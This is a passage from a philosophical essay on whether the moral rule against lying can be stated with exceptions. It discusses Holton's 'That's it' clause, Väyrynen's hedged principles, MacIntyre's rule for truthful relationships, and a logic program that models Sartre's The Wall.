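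In the example, the values already compress the verdicts without loss. Five numbers produce all 16 verdicts, and six produce all 32. Someone who knew the weights but tried to state them as a rule with exceptions would end up with a longer and less accurate description. The loss would then come from converting values into verdicts about kinds of case.

Kleiman-Weiner (2017) proposed a computational model of moral learning in which learners watch what others do and judge, and infer how much weight those others give to different people's interests. Such a learner could judge new lies well and still give only a rough list of exceptions when asked for one. The model shows how people might learn morality, though they may learn it in some other way.

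But real values may not simply add up. The invented formula gives a false promise in Diplomacy a score of 4 − 1 − 2 − 4 = −3 and forbids it, because the promise serves the player who makes it and the other player could use the truth. Most players would call the promise fair. In a formula that only adds, consent can outweigh the reasons against lying but can't remove them. Adding 4 points whenever C and S occur together would raise the score to 1 and permit the promise, but each correction like this makes the formula longer.

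Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, thinks a full description of human values would be very long. He was considering what a programmer would have to write down for an AI to act well without learning anything more from people, and he thought no simple goal would be enough. If he is right, the weights could be as hard to manage as the list of exceptions.

Even a short and exact formula can give wrong answers if people misjudge the features. Suppose the widow could do nothing with the truth and the nurse gains nothing by lying to her. The lie scores 5 if the grief it spares the widow counts as grave harm and −1 if it doesn't, but the weights don't help the nurse decide whether the grief is grave.

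### The argument that there must be a pattern

The philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that moral verdicts must follow some pattern in the non-moral facts. They begin with how judgements change as people learn more. Someone hears that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise saved a life and judges it right. When she learns that many more people died as a result, she judges it wrong again.

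Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out the rest of the argument. People learn moral words from a limited number of examples, yet they can apply them to new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think the best explanation is that the acts people call wrong have something in common, which learners pick up. What they have in common can be a set of alternative features. If every game has at least one of the features F1, F2 and F3, then all games share the property of having F1 or F2 or F3. Wrong acts could share a property of this kind with many more alternatives.

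The opposing view is the shapelessness thesis, which philosophers usually trace to McDowell. It holds that nothing non-moral unites all the acts to which a moral word applies, so a person could group these acts correctly only by understanding the word. Väyrynen points out in *Shapelessness in Context* (2014) that this is a claim about what is possible in principle, so even a pattern too complicated for anyone to think or put into words would contradict it. If the thesis is true of wrong lies, no exact rule in purely non-moral terms could capture what they have in common, however long the rule was.

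Tsu defends shapelessness by suggesting other ways people might learn moral words. In experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, people recognised robins as birds faster than they recognised penguins as birds. This suggests they had learned what typical birds are like, rather than a feature that all birds share. Similarly, a child could learn from typical wrong lies, those told to cheat somebody, and judge other lies by how closely they resemble them.

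Tsu also mentions the word "jade", which people apply consistently to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemistry. All jade is either jadeite or nephrite, but Tsu thinks that property is too trivial to count as a pattern.

These replies weaken the pattern argument, but they don't all support the claim that rules must be lossy. "Jadeite or nephrite" may explain nothing about jade, but it is a short and exact rule for using the word. A similar two-item list would satisfy someone who wanted a usable rule about lying, even if it were trivial. Rosch's findings fit the compression argument better. A person who judges by resemblance to typical cases relies on a summary, which is least reliable for unusual cases, such as penguins among birds.

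Even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that learners pick up a pattern, that pattern might match the correct verdicts only roughly. Levine's participants had all learned the word "wrong", yet they divided almost evenly over the manager who lies to an employee on the day before her wedding. People also don't have to be able to state the pattern. Churchland observes in *Rules* that many animals know what behaviour their group accepts, though they have no language for expressing rules.

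The case for shapelessness is no stronger. Väyrynen found no direct argument for it in the literature, and McDowell claimed only to be removing a "prejudice" against it. Väyrynen adds that many words outside morality may be shapeless too. For example, perhaps nothing unites all pains except that they are pains. So there may still be an exact rule about lying in non-moral terms, though nobody has found one.

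### Utilitarians and Kantians

The utilitarian standard, that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, fits in one sentence and covers every case. But it is hard to apply, because a speaker would have to work out how a lie would affect everybody it touches. *On the computational complexity of ethics* studies this kind of difficulty in moral theories, using computer scientists' methods for measuring how hard a problem is.

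For utilitarians, the main problem is that they lack the time and information to work out what the standard requires, and a longer rulebook would not provide either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they usually treat common-sense maxims as rules of thumb that work well enough for normal people. Some go further and hold that the principle of utility implies that people should reject it, because trying to follow it would produce less happiness.

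A person can also combine a rule with calculation. Friedrich (2025), in *The geometry of moral decision making*, models duty as a regularisation term, which in statistics is a penalty that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely. The rule pulls the decision away from the act with the highest expected utility, and a separate number sets how strong the pull is. When applying the model to constitutional rights, Friedrich leaves this number for a legislature or court to choose, so the mathematics doesn't determine how much weight a rule deserves.

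Kantians, who are deontologists, reject the idea that the rule against lying stands for some other value. On one definition that Rawling reports in *Deontology*, a deontologist states moral duties as rules and does not judge acts by how good their consequences are. An online commenter in *Deontology for consequentialists* suggests that such systems consist of "cached rules" that usually work and that people have come to treat as axioms. The commenter admits that this might be unfair to deontologists, and it is unfair to Kant, whose duty of truthfulness did not depend on consequences.

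Consequentialists can adopt strict rules for the sake of their results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes this as an attempt to mimic the attractive parts of deontology. Someone who follows "never lie" for its results has to admit that the rule is sometimes wrong. Kant did not have to admit this, because he thought the same principle both explains why acts are wrong and guides people in deciding what to do.

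The worked example can represent something close to Kant's view if every lie has 10 points against it instead of 1. The highest possible score is then 6 + 4 − 10 = 0, so lying is never right, and "never lie" compresses all 16 verdicts into two words without loss. Kant would have rejected the scoring, because a big enough harm could still outweigh 10 points. But the change shows that a rule's shortness is no evidence that it is wrong. "Never lie" is lossy only if something can justify a lie, and Kant's critics have to argue for that separately.

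## Rules that end in "unless"

Someone who can't list every justified lie may still want to say that there is a rule against lying. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought this was reasonable. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagined a person who has promised to visit a friend but finds that going would mean neglecting someone who is dangerously ill. She should break the promise, but nobody would conclude that there is no rule about keeping promises. Hart thought the exceptions to such rules were "incapable of exhaustive statement", and added, "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." Holton (2010), in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, quotes this passage and tries to explain how it could be true.

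Hart had just discussed what he called open texture, the unclear edges of general words. If a sign bans vehicles from a park, it is unclear whether a child may ride a bicycle there. Holton points out that the broken promise raises a different problem, because it was clearly a promise. A sharper definition of lying might likewise settle whether a servant lies when she says that Madam is not at home, but it would not help with the murderer at the door, since the householder's answer is a lie by almost any definition.

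Exceptions can even be evidence that people accept a rule. Holton traces this idea to Cicero's defence of Lucius Cornelius Balbus, from Gades, whose Roman citizenship had been challenged in court. Some of Rome's treaties with other peoples forbade granting them citizenship, but the treaty with Gades did not. Cicero argued that these prohibitions were exceptions, so the general policy must have been to allow such grants. Similarly, a woman who says "I had to lie, he was going to kill her" is explaining why her case is special, which she wouldn't need to do if she thought lying was generally fine. As Holton says, this shows only that she believes in the rule, and she could still be wrong about it.

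### Holton's "That's it"

Hart didn't say what should follow "unless". A complete list of exceptions would contradict his claim that nobody can state them all. But "do not lie unless there is reason to" is empty, since "do not whistle unless there is reason to" is just as true.

Holton's solution is a clause that refers to all the other moral rules without listing them. A lie is wrong unless some other true rule, together with the facts of the case, overturns that verdict. He first developed this idea in his half of Cullity and Holton (2002), *Particularism and Moral Theory*, where he called his position principled particularism. It depends on the difference between two claims:

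- **A:** There is a finite set of moral rules from which, given the non-moral facts, every correct verdict follows.
- **B:** For every correct verdict, there is a finite set of moral rules from which, given the non-moral facts, it follows.

Holton rejects A and accepts B. Every case can have a rule that settles it, even if no finite list of rules settles them all. He compares ethics with arithmetic, where Kurt Gödel proved that no finite list of axioms yields all the truths and no falsehoods. This doesn't make arithmetic arbitrary or impossible to learn. The comparison shows that principled particularism is coherent, but Holton has no comparable proof. He admits that the best evidence against A is that every attempt to find such rules has failed.

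Claim B faces a logical problem. The argument "Lies are wrong, this is a lie, so this is wrong" is deductively valid, and adding a premise can't make a valid argument invalid. So if the householder's lie is right, one of the original premises must be false, and it can only be "lies are wrong". Any rule with an exception then seems to be false, and a false rule can't justify anything.

Holton therefore builds into each argument the claim that it has left out nothing relevant. His own example is killing in self-defence, but the form is the same for lying. The argument against the householder's lie becomes:

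1. This is a lie.
2. For every act x, if x is a lie and That's it, you may not do x.
3. That's it.
4. So you may not do this.

"That's it" means that no true moral rule and set of true non-moral statements supersede the ones in this argument. Suppose an argument relies on the facts F1 to Fm, and another relies on the facts G1 to Gn. The rule and facts of the G argument supersede those of the F argument if

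(i) (G1 & … & Gn) entails (F1 & … & Fm), but not the other way round, and

(ii) the two verdicts are incompatible.

In other words, the G argument takes account of everything the F argument did and something more, and it reaches a conflicting verdict. The argument for the householder's lie meets both conditions:

1. This is a lie.
2. It protects an innocent person from a murderer.
3. For every act x, if x is a lie, and x protects an innocent person from a murderer, and That's it, you may do x.
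4. That's it.
5. So you may do this.

Both arguments are valid, but the argument against the lie has a false premise, "That's it", because there is also a murderer to consider. If a man lies to sell a car and nothing about his case excuses it, the same argument is sound, and he has done wrong.

Someone could go on inventing facts about the householder. Perhaps the lie will send the murderer next door, where a family is at home, so the householder must not tell it. Perhaps the family are armed police officers waiting to arrest him, so she may tell it after all. If Hart is right, there is always another possible fact that would reverse the verdict. Holton replies that a possible fact affects a verdict only if it is true. If there are no police officers next door, the householder can ignore the rule about them.

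### The repair and the charge of circularity

Holton had to repair his definition of supersession. He first wrote it for rules that lead straight from the facts to a verdict, but then he added "That's it" to every rule, so none of them had that form any longer. He couldn't treat "That's it" as one more fact, because it refers to "this argument" and so means something different in each argument. In the argument for the lie, it means that nothing supersedes that argument. This can't entail that nothing supersedes the argument against the lie, because the argument for the lie supersedes it. The repaired definition covers rules that contain "That's it", but leaves the clause out when comparing the facts.

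This makes the definitions circular, because the definition of "That's it" uses supersession and the definition of supersession now uses "That's it". Holton thinks the circle is harmless and that people have to understand the two notions together. He is probably right about the comparison of facts, since anyone can see that "a lie that protects an innocent person" is more specific than "a lie" without knowing what "That's it" means.

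The philosopher Timothy Williamson raised a more troublesome objection. Take the absurd rule "if x is a lie and That's it, you must do x." To refute it, we need a lie that nobody has to tell, in a case where "That's it" holds. The car seller's lie seems ideal. But now consider this rule:

*If x is a lie, and grass is green, and That's it, you may not do x.*

Grass is green, so this rule and its facts contain more information than the absurd rule and its facts. They also lead to a conflicting verdict, so they supersede the absurd rule. This makes "That's it" false whenever someone argues from the absurd rule, so no case can ever refute it. The same trick would protect every other bad moral rule.

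Holton answers that the sentence about grass isn't a moral rule, because a moral rule contains nothing unnecessary. He admits that he hasn't worked out the details. His answer is sensible, but it requires knowing which facts matter morally before one can tell a real exception from padding. "That's it" means that no exception applies, but it doesn't help one find exceptions.

Other moral theories need something similar to the "unless" clause, so it is less peculiar than it looks. Suppose a man's rule for parties is to talk to the most influential guest. He can't work out whom to approach from a list of guests unless he knows the list is complete. Likewise, a utilitarian who adds up the pleasures and pains a lie will cause has to assume that she has included all of them.

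### How an open rule can bind

Holton accepts that people can't use his rules as a procedure for making decisions. The householder can't check an unlimited number of other rules while the murderer waits. John Horty, who studies the logic of reasoning with exceptions, criticised a similar proposal because nobody could verify that its open-ended clauses didn't apply. He preferred a default logic, in which people draw the usual conclusion and withdraw it if they learn of an exception.

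Holton also uses his rules to check a first reaction and to justify the decision to other people. He cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that people usually reach moral verdicts quickly and construct arguments for them afterwards. So Holton's rules work better as standards for judging a decision than as guides for making one. They can explain why the householder's lie was right even if she never thought about any rule.

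A rule with an open "unless" clause can still bind people. Any liar can claim to be an exception, but he can be mistaken. Whether a true moral rule excuses the car seller doesn't depend on what he says or would like to believe.

Judges are a harder case, because a judge who recognises a new exception creates a legal rule. If the rules about making exceptions also end in "unless", a judge could apparently decide any case in any way. Holton thinks judges' attitudes prevent this, because judges feel bound by more than the written rules. In 1898, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that its own past decisions would bind it. The ruling would have achieved nothing if the judges hadn't already respected precedent. In 1966, the court announced that it would depart from past decisions when it seemed right to do so. A rule against lying that ends in "unless" probably also depends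 on people's attitudes, because somebody eager to find an exception will usually think of one.

### Normal conditions

Mark Lance and Margaret Little doubt that every exception has to come from another moral rule. In an article in Brendel and Jäger's *Contextualisms in Epistemology* (2005), they compare "lying is wrong" with claims such as "fish eggs develop into fish" and "matches light when struck". They think the claim about fish eggs describes what happens in privileged conditions, the ones that reveal what fish eggs are. It can't be a statistic, because most fish eggs never become fish, and Lance and Little deny that it has to be shorthand for a longer claim without exceptions. A review of *Challenging Moral Particularism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, which discusses their later work, reports that they call such generalisations "porous".

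On their view, normal and exceptional cases don't have equal standing, because people understand the exceptions by reference to the normal cases. The blogger Peter Levine (not the psychologist Emma Levine) quotes their example of pain. Athletic challenges are meaningful partly because pain is normally bad, so the pain of a marathon need not be bad. Bluffing seems to work similarly. A successful bluff is entertaining because people normally expect one another to tell the truth.

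Holton's theory and Lance and Little's theory both permit a lie in the card game Bluffing, but for different reasons. For Holton, another moral rule has to supersede the rule against lying, perhaps one about games that everyone has agreed to play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that for Lance and Little, the rule against lying may lose its point in such a game, so no competing rule is needed.

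This affects what the player owes afterwards. Holton's arguments end in "you may do this" for both the player and the householder, so they don't show whether the reason against lying was outweighed or cancelled. Jonathan Dancy objected that Holton's theory couldn't make sense of reasons that count for or against an act without settling the matter, and Holton replied that he was unsure what to make of this worry. But he said his view is compatible with regret when someone justifiably breaks a rule. Lance and Little's theory implies more directly that the player has nothing to regret, which seems right.

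Tsu first applied the game of Bluffing to this debate, as an objection to Lance and Little. *How the Ceteris Paribus Principles of Morality Lie* (Tsu 2009) quotes their claim that lying "is always wrong-making", meaning that it always counts against an act. Lying in Bluffing doesn't count against anything, so Tsu concludes that they are mistaken. But their article in Brendel and Jäger's volume says that lying is not even prima facie wrong in Diplomacy, and Robinson's *Moral Principles Are Not Moral Laws* quotes another passage that calls lying only "defeasibly wrong-making". Bluffing therefore seems to be an example of their theory rather than a counterexample.

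Tsu's objection to the phrase "privileged conditions" is better. If these are the conditions that reveal the nature of lying, someone has to show that lying has one. A biologist can protect fish eggs from predators and pollution to see what they become, but nobody can study a lie apart from its speaker, motive, hearer and consequences. And if privileged conditions are just the ones in which lying is wrong, the rule is a tautology.

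Lance and Little answer that people who understand a concept know which conditions to treat as normal. Someone who understands matches, for example, doesn't strike them under water. Tsu replies that inhabitants of Atlantis could treat being under water as normal and be just as sensible about when to strike a match, so sensible behaviour doesn't show which conditions are privileged. Robinson adds that, on Lance and Little's view, which conditions are privileged depends on people's purposes and not on facts about lying. He concludes that their theory can't explain what makes a moral generalisation more than a mere generalisation.

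This weakness matters most in disputed cases. The dismissed job applicant might sincerely think an interview is like a card game, while the employer thinks people should tell the truth in interviews. Both could fully understand the word "lie". Settling their disagreement would require knowing why lying is normally wrong. With the theory of hedged principles, Väyrynen tries to use that reason to find the exceptions.

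### "Tigers have stripes"

The philosopher Ravi Thakral thinks that moral rules are generics, which are general statements that don't specify "all" or "most". "Tigers have stripes" is a generic, and a tiger without stripes would not make it false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thakral emphasises that some generics allow many more exceptions than others. "Mosquitoes have wings" allows few, but "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is true although most mosquitoes don't. "Pleasure is good" might have far fewer exceptions than "stealing is wrong". A rule against torturing babies just for fun might have none, like the chess rule that bishops move diagonally.

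Thakral's view fits the way people talk about lying. MacIntyre's Americans could recite their exceptions and still sincerely believe that lying is wrong. But we can infer little about a particular case from a generic. Ducks lay eggs, though the duck on the pond may not, since it may be male. Likewise, "lying is wrong" doesn't by itself give the householder much reason to think her lie is wrong.

So Thakral's theory makes no prediction about Bluffing. "Lying is wrong" remains true whether or not lying is wrong in the game, and a player has to find out which is the case in some other way. This makes the rule very hard to refute, but also less useful than Lance and Little's version, under which an exception at least needs explaining.

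Lerner and Leslie (2013), in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, discuss a tendency to treat generics, such as "lying is wrong", as though they had no exceptions. They argue that this tendency explains why general moral principles seem intuitively right, and that the intuition therefore does not justify believing in them. If so, a child who hears "lying is wrong" may conclude that all lies are wrong, though the adult didn't say that. This doesn't refute anyone who, like Kant, has an argument for a strict rule.

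### A program for *The Wall*

Programmers have long used rules that hold by default. In October 2026, Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, applied such rules to lying. They wrote them in Answer Set Programming, a language in which a conclusion can depend on the absence of an exception. The central rule for principles that allow exceptions is:

*An act is impermissible if it violates a principle and no exception applies.*

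Icard and colleagues' main example is Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which Pablo Ibbieta gives away his comrade Gris by a lie that happens to be true. In their simplified version, Pablo believes that Gris is at his family's house, and the interrogators ask twice where Gris is. Pablo first says that Gris is in Madrid, which is false. He then says that Gris is in the cemetery, and they find Gris there and kill him.

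The program contains five sets of rules:

- The *Kantian* rules forbid lying and also forbid enabling a killing.
- The *right-to-truth* rules, based on the view of Constant's that Kant attacked, allow a lie if the hearer is a murderer.
- The *worse-truth* rules, a variant of Constant's view, allow a lie if the speaker expects the truth to have worse results.
- The *expected-results* rules permit only the choices that the speaker expects to turn out best.
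- The *actual-results* rules permit only the choices that really do turn out best.

Both sets of rules based on Constant also forbid an answer that the speaker expects to lead to a killing. Icard and colleagues first assume that Pablo can neither keep silent nor escape, and judge each answer separately. The verdicts on his two lies are then:

| Rules | "He is in Madrid" | "He is in the cemetery" |
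|---|---|---|
| Kantian | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Right-to-truth | Permitted | Permitted |
| Worse-truth | Permitted | Permitted |
| Expected-results | Permitted | Permitted |
| Actual-results | Permitted | Forbidden |

The Kantian rules also forbid the honest answer, because Pablo expects it to get Gris killed. That leaves Pablo with nothing he may say. Kant himself would have had Pablo answer honestly, but Icard and colleagues added the maxim about killing to show how two absolute duties can conflict.

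Whether Pablo can stay silent or escape considerably changes the results. When Icard and colleagues run the program, they let him refuse to answer and let him try to escape if his captors go to Madrid to check his story. The expected-results rules then permit only the plan of saying "Madrid" and escaping. The Kantian conflict should disappear, because a silent Pablo neither lies nor gets Gris killed, though his captors will hurt him for refusing.

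### New facts and new rules

Icard and colleagues claim that handling a new moral situation "amounts to adjusting parameters, not rules". They support this with two variants of the story, neither of which required changing a rule. In one, they add the fact that the interrogators would believe the answer "Madrid". In the other, the person asking is a good friend of Pablo's who has a private motive for killing Gris, and Pablo answers that Gris is in the cemetery. Here they delete the statement that the questioner is a murderer. The right-to-truth rules then forbid the lie, while the worse-truth rules still permit it.

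But the rules stayed the same because the programmers had already answered the moral question when they chose the facts, by deciding that the friend was not a murderer. In the program, "murderer" means a murderer by nature, so a friend who only has a motive to kill one person doesn't qualify. Constant might well have disagreed, since he held that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others, and this friend would use the truth to kill Gris.

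Setting the numbers also means deciding moral questions. The program scores a killing at −4 and a harm such as the interrogators' revenge on Pablo at −3. Pablo believes the honest answer would get Gris killed, which scores −4. He believes the lie about the cemetery would send the interrogators to the wrong place and get him hurt when they returned, which scores −3. The worse-truth rules therefore allow the lie by a single point. If hurting Pablo also scored −4, the same rules would forbid the lie.

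Some situations do need a new rule. Suppose we gave the program a round of Bluffing. Nobody at the table is a murderer, and telling the truth about one's cards would neither kill nor harm anyone, so both sets of rules based on Constant would forbid the bluff. A programmer could get round this by entering the other players as murderers, which would be absurd. She could give points for winning, but then the rules might also allow a player to win by inventing a story about a sick child. The obvious solution is to change the rules by adding an exception for lies that the players have agreed to allow.

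Icard and colleagues' claim is therefore true of cases that differ only in features already included in the program. They limit the claim to cases whose consequences a causal model can predict, and they say the program doesn't settle the dispute between Kant and Constant. The program treats a statement as false unless someone has entered it or it follows from the entries. This partly answers Horty's worry about open-ended clauses, because the program can quickly check that no exception applies. But it can do so only because its programmers have finished the list of exceptions, which Hart thought nobody could do for a real moral rule.

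## Deriving exceptions from the reason not to lie

A library forbids talking because talking disturbs people who are reading. The librarian may chat with a colleague after closing time, when there is nobody to disturb, and she may shout to warn readers of a fire, because their safety matters more than quiet. The rule doesn't need to list either exception, since anyone who knows the reason for the rule can work them out.

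Perhaps people can do the same with lying. Instead of listing the permitted lies, or leaving them to an "unless" clause as Holton did, they would ask why lying is wrong and look for lies to which that reason doesn't apply. (Levine's idea of unnecessary harm also puts one explanation in place of a list, but it explains which lies people accept, not why lying is normally wrong.)

### Hedged principles

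Väyrynen, in *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles* (2009), starts from the thought that if being a lie counts against a statement, we can ask why it does. He calls the answer the normative basis of the reason. It might be that lies damage trust, that they wrong the hearer, or something else. Let B stand for whichever property it is. His theory then has two parts:

1. The fact that a statement is a lie is always a reason against making it, provided that the lie has B.
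2. Where that fact is no reason against the statement, this is a permissible exception when, and because, the lie lacks B.

In the library, B is disturbing readers. The presence of B explains why the rule normally applies, and its absence explains the exceptions.

The principle doesn't specify what B is, so people with very different moral theories can accept it. A strict Kantian might think that lying is wrong because it fails to treat the hearer as an end in herself, and that every lie does this. Her hedged principle would then have no exceptions. Without some view about B, one can't use the principle to decide any case, and Väyrynen leaves the choice of B to the rest of moral philosophy.

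"Lying is wrong" can mean that B always gives people some reason not to lie, or that it always gives them a decisive one. A lie is an exception on both readings if the reason against it is cancelled, but only on the second if that reason is merely outweighed. The first reading is more useful here because it keeps these two kinds of permitted lie apart.

Hedged principles also cover exceptions to exceptions. A promise made under threat usually doesn't bind the person who made it. But if someone uses threats to make a man promise not to commit a murder he is planning, he surely ought to keep that promise. A list of exceptions would need a new clause for this case, whereas Väyrynen would ask only whether the promise has whatever makes promises binding.

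A moral rule can be true however common its exceptions are. Väyrynen considers a violent world, like the one in the *Mad Max* films, where most killings are necessary self-defence. Killing is still wrong there for the usual reason, although the reason seldom applies. Likewise, "lying is wrong" could be true in an occupied city where most lies protect people from the secret police.

Väyrynen thinks a bare list of exceptions would be inferior even if it were complete, because it wouldn't explain why those cases are exceptions. Someone who could explain them could use the explanation to judge new cases, and would no longer need the list. He still recommends thinking about examples, since that is how people find out what B is.

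### Two theories and six cases

Väyrynen illustrates this with two simple theories, without defending either. On the trust theory, the fact that a statement is a lie counts against it when, and because, the lie helps to undermine a beneficial practice such as trusting other people's word. On the owed-truth theory, which is close to Constant's view, it counts against the statement when, and because, the speaker owes the hearer the truth.

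The table shows what happens to the reason against lying in each test case. Väyrynen discusses Diplomacy, white lies about someone's appearance, and lies to people who mean to harm the innocent. The other entries are inferences from his definitions.

| Case | Trust theory | Owed-truth theory |
|---|---|---|
| Murderer at the door | Cancelled | Cancelled |
| Dying woman and her doctor | Counts, may be outweighed | Counts, may be outweighed |
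| Colleague's suit | Cancelled if the damage is negligible | Counts a little, probably outweighed |
| False promise of support in Diplomacy | Cancelled | Cancelled |
| Dismissed job applicant | Counts, not outweighed | Counts, unless the employer has no right to know |
| Widow with dementia | Weak, perhaps cancelled | Counts if she can still understand, may be outweighed |

The owed-truth theory easily handles the case of the murderer, since nobody owes him information that he will use to kill. The trust theory needs a longer argument, because Kant thought that even this lie undermined trust. Väyrynen argues that if the householder had a reason not to lie, anyone who wanted to harm an innocent person could give her a duty of truthfulness just by asking her for information. A practice that worked like that would hardly be beneficial, so her lie doesn't undermine a beneficial practice.

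This argument goes too far if it covers everyone with bad intentions. A hostage-taker can surrender instead of shooting if he trusts the police, so his trust is useful to the hostages. A trust theorist should therefore say that there is a reason against the negotiator's false promise of safe passage, even if other reasons outweigh it. An owed-truth theorist could say that the hostage-taker has no claim to the truth, so the negotiator has no such reason to outweigh.

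Under the trust theory, the reason not to lie doesn't apply in Diplomacy as long as the lies don't make the players trust one another less outside the game. Under the owed-truth theory, it doesn't apply because everyone agreed to play a game that includes such lies. Under both theories, it is wrong for a player to win a truce with a false story about a sick child, because his friends will be slower to believe the next such story and they never agreed to lies about family illness. The earlier attempt to amend "never lie" one case at a time needed a separate clause for this player.

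The theories disagree about the player who always invents family tragedies. If lying is wrong because it reduces trust, there is little reason against his next story, since his friends stopped believing him long ago. Under the owed-truth theory, he still owes them the truth, because they expect his lies but have not agreed to them. The owed-truth theory gives the better answer, because it would be strange if a man could cancel the reason against lying by lying so often that nobody believed him.

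The theories also differ on secret lies. Suppose that only the doctor knows the dying woman's prognosis, and that she will die tonight. Nobody will ever discover his lie, so it can't make anyone trust doctors less. On the trust theory, the reason against lying almost disappears, but on the owed-truth theory it is as strong as ever. Mill gave a partial answer in a passage that MacIntyre quotes, where he says that weakening one's own feeling for truthfulness is among the most harmful things a person can do. Even a secret lie might weaken that feeling in the doctor.

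A single kind lie about a colleague's suit barely affects trust, but if everyone told such lies, nobody could learn anything from a compliment. So the trust theory gives different answers depending on whether one considers the single lie or the habit. Väyrynen thinks that in many cases it is better to say that there is something wrong with a white lie, but that other considerations outweigh that wrong.

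The applicant's lie is hardest to justify on the trust theory, since employers rely on what candidates tell them and she lies only for her own advantage. On the owed-truth theory, her case depends on whether the prospective employer has a right to know why she left her last job. He might have a right to know that she was fired for theft, but not that she was fired for refusing to date her manager.

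The widow may forget the nurse's answer within minutes, so the lie may do little damage to her trust. It could still do some, because some of the residents Staller and colleagues observed sensed that something was wrong. The owed-truth theory's answer depends on whether the nurse still owes her the truth about her husband, the same question that made her case difficult for Grotius and Donagan.

The two theories thus agree about what to do in several cases, but it is hard to check whether they are right that a reason is cancelled. Väyrynen (2018), in *Reasons and Moral Principles*, points out that examples alone can't settle whether a reason has been cancelled or outweighed. Two people can be equally sure that the householder should lie, while one thinks she has no reason not to and the other thinks she has a weak one. Asking whether she owes anyone amends afterwards helps only a little, because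 people who disagree about the reason will probably disagree about the amends too.

### A rule for truthful relationships

MacIntyre also wanted exceptions that follow from the reason for the rule. He agreed with Kant that a moral rule can't have exceptions that people add when they need them. He therefore looked for a single principle that forbids almost every lie and requires the remaining few. He rejected the form "Never tell a lie, except when" because it makes the exceptions look like afterthoughts.

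MacIntyre's main example is a Dutch housewife during the Nazi occupation. Just before the Nazis arrested her Jewish neighbour, she took in the neighbour's child and promised to care for it as a parent. When an official asked whether all the children in the house were her own, she lied. MacIntyre could not avoid concluding that she would have failed in her duty to the child if she had done anything else.

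MacIntyre then asked why truthfulness matters. People need honesty to learn about their faults from others, to criticise and improve their relationships, and to keep their fantasies about themselves in check. A successful liar gains illegitimate power over the hearer, which corrupts their relationship. But the official was already using power illegitimately, so MacIntyre thought the power the housewife gained by lying to him was legitimate.

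The rule he proposed, which he meant people to follow whatever the consequences, has three parts:

- Be "unqualifiedly truthful" in all your relationships.
- Lie to aggressors only to protect those relationships against them.
- Even then, lie only if no less harmful defence would be effective.

The last part explains why the housewife should lie to the official rather than kill him. Killing him would have brought reprisals against the whole community, including the children.

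This rule allows the householder to lie to the murderer, and probably requires it, since he is an aggressor and the man in her house is her friend. None of the other test cases involves an aggressor, so the doctor, the applicant and the nurse must not lie. The rule also forbids lying to a colleague who asks about his suit, though MacIntyre wanted people to combine truthfulness with tact and charity.

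Taken literally, the rule also forbids the false promise in Diplomacy, which seems a mistake by MacIntyre's own reasoning. A bluff that everybody has agreed to allow gives the player no illegitimate power and corrupts no friendship, so MacIntyre's reason against lying supports an exception that his rule leaves out. The obvious repair is to ask, as Väyrynen recommends, whether the reason applies. But then someone could ask the same about the nurse's lie to the widow. The rule forbids that lie, yet it is far from clear that a comforting answer corrupts the nurse's relationship with her.

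MacIntyre objected to weighing truthfulness against a life, as he did to Sidgwick's weighing. He said instead that the housewife's lie serves the same purpose as ordinary honesty. Yet the last part of his rule requires people to compare the harm of a lie with the harm of other defences, which is still a kind of weighing. They also have to decide who counts as an aggressor. The official clearly was one, but a man hiding his savings from a foreign power's tax collector might sincerely think the collector is one too. An article about the lectures, *Putting Truth To Practice*, objects that the rule "suffers from Kantian abstraction".

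### Whether the real rule has exceptions

The blogger Said Achmiz (2019) argues in *The Real Rules Have No Exceptions* that a good rule shouldn't have exceptions. He gives the example of someone who resolves not to eat cookies and then comes across the best cookies in the state. If these cookies are a legitimate exception, Achmiz says, the dieter should replace his rule with one that allows for them. If he isn't willing to change the rule, the exception can't be very compelling, and he should leave the cookies alone.

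Achmiz calls exceptions "a fiction", arguing that the actual rule is the stated rule together with the criteria for legitimate exceptions, and that this actual rule has no exceptions. On this view, someone who says "never lie" but would lie to the murderer has never followed that rule.

Hedged principles fit this description well. "Don't lie" may have many exceptions, but "don't tell lies that have feature B" has none if B always counts against a lie. The number of exceptions to a rule therefore depends partly on how fully the rule is stated. Stating the criteria is useful because it prevents a person from insisting on "Never tell a lie" while leaving the exceptions vague. A salesman who allows himself to lie to customers would have to write down "unless there is money in it", and might be uncomfortable with that exception once he saw it.

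But people may be unable to write their criteria out. If McDowell is right, any code a wise person wrote would leave out some of her judgement. Achmiz's advice to keep rules simple and check them regularly for complexity makes such omissions more likely. Someone who wanted to leave nothing out could write "never lie unless I judge this case to be special". This rule has no exceptions, but it gives others little help in predicting when she will lie and doesn't restrain her much.

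Even a perfect statement of her criteria would only describe the rule she follows. The salesman follows a rule too, and it is a bad one. B is supposed to be what makes lies wrong, and a person can be mistaken about that however carefully she describes her own habits.

Väyrynen doesn't think people need a full statement of B to use it. Dancy says he values freedom of expression without any definite idea why, and he thinks this is a problem for principles that are meant to include their own explanation. Väyrynen replies that someone in this position can still know it is wrong to censor the press. She may suspect that the reason has something to do with democracy or personal autonomy, and that suspicion is enough to judge many cases reliably. Her judgement will be less reliable in unfamiliar cases, but it will improve as she understands the reason better.

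This seems right about Diplomacy. Players can see without a theory of trust that a false promise in the game is harmless. It is less reassuring about the job applicant, because people who share a rough idea of why lying is wrong still disagree about her.

### Disagreement about the reason

Nobody has shown what B is, and trust and what speakers owe are not the only candidates. Fehige and Wessels (2019), in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, think that a person's welfare consists in the fulfilment of her desires. On most subjects, most people desire, for its own sake, not to have false beliefs. Deceiving someone therefore usually makes her worse off, even if she never finds out and nothing else comes of it.

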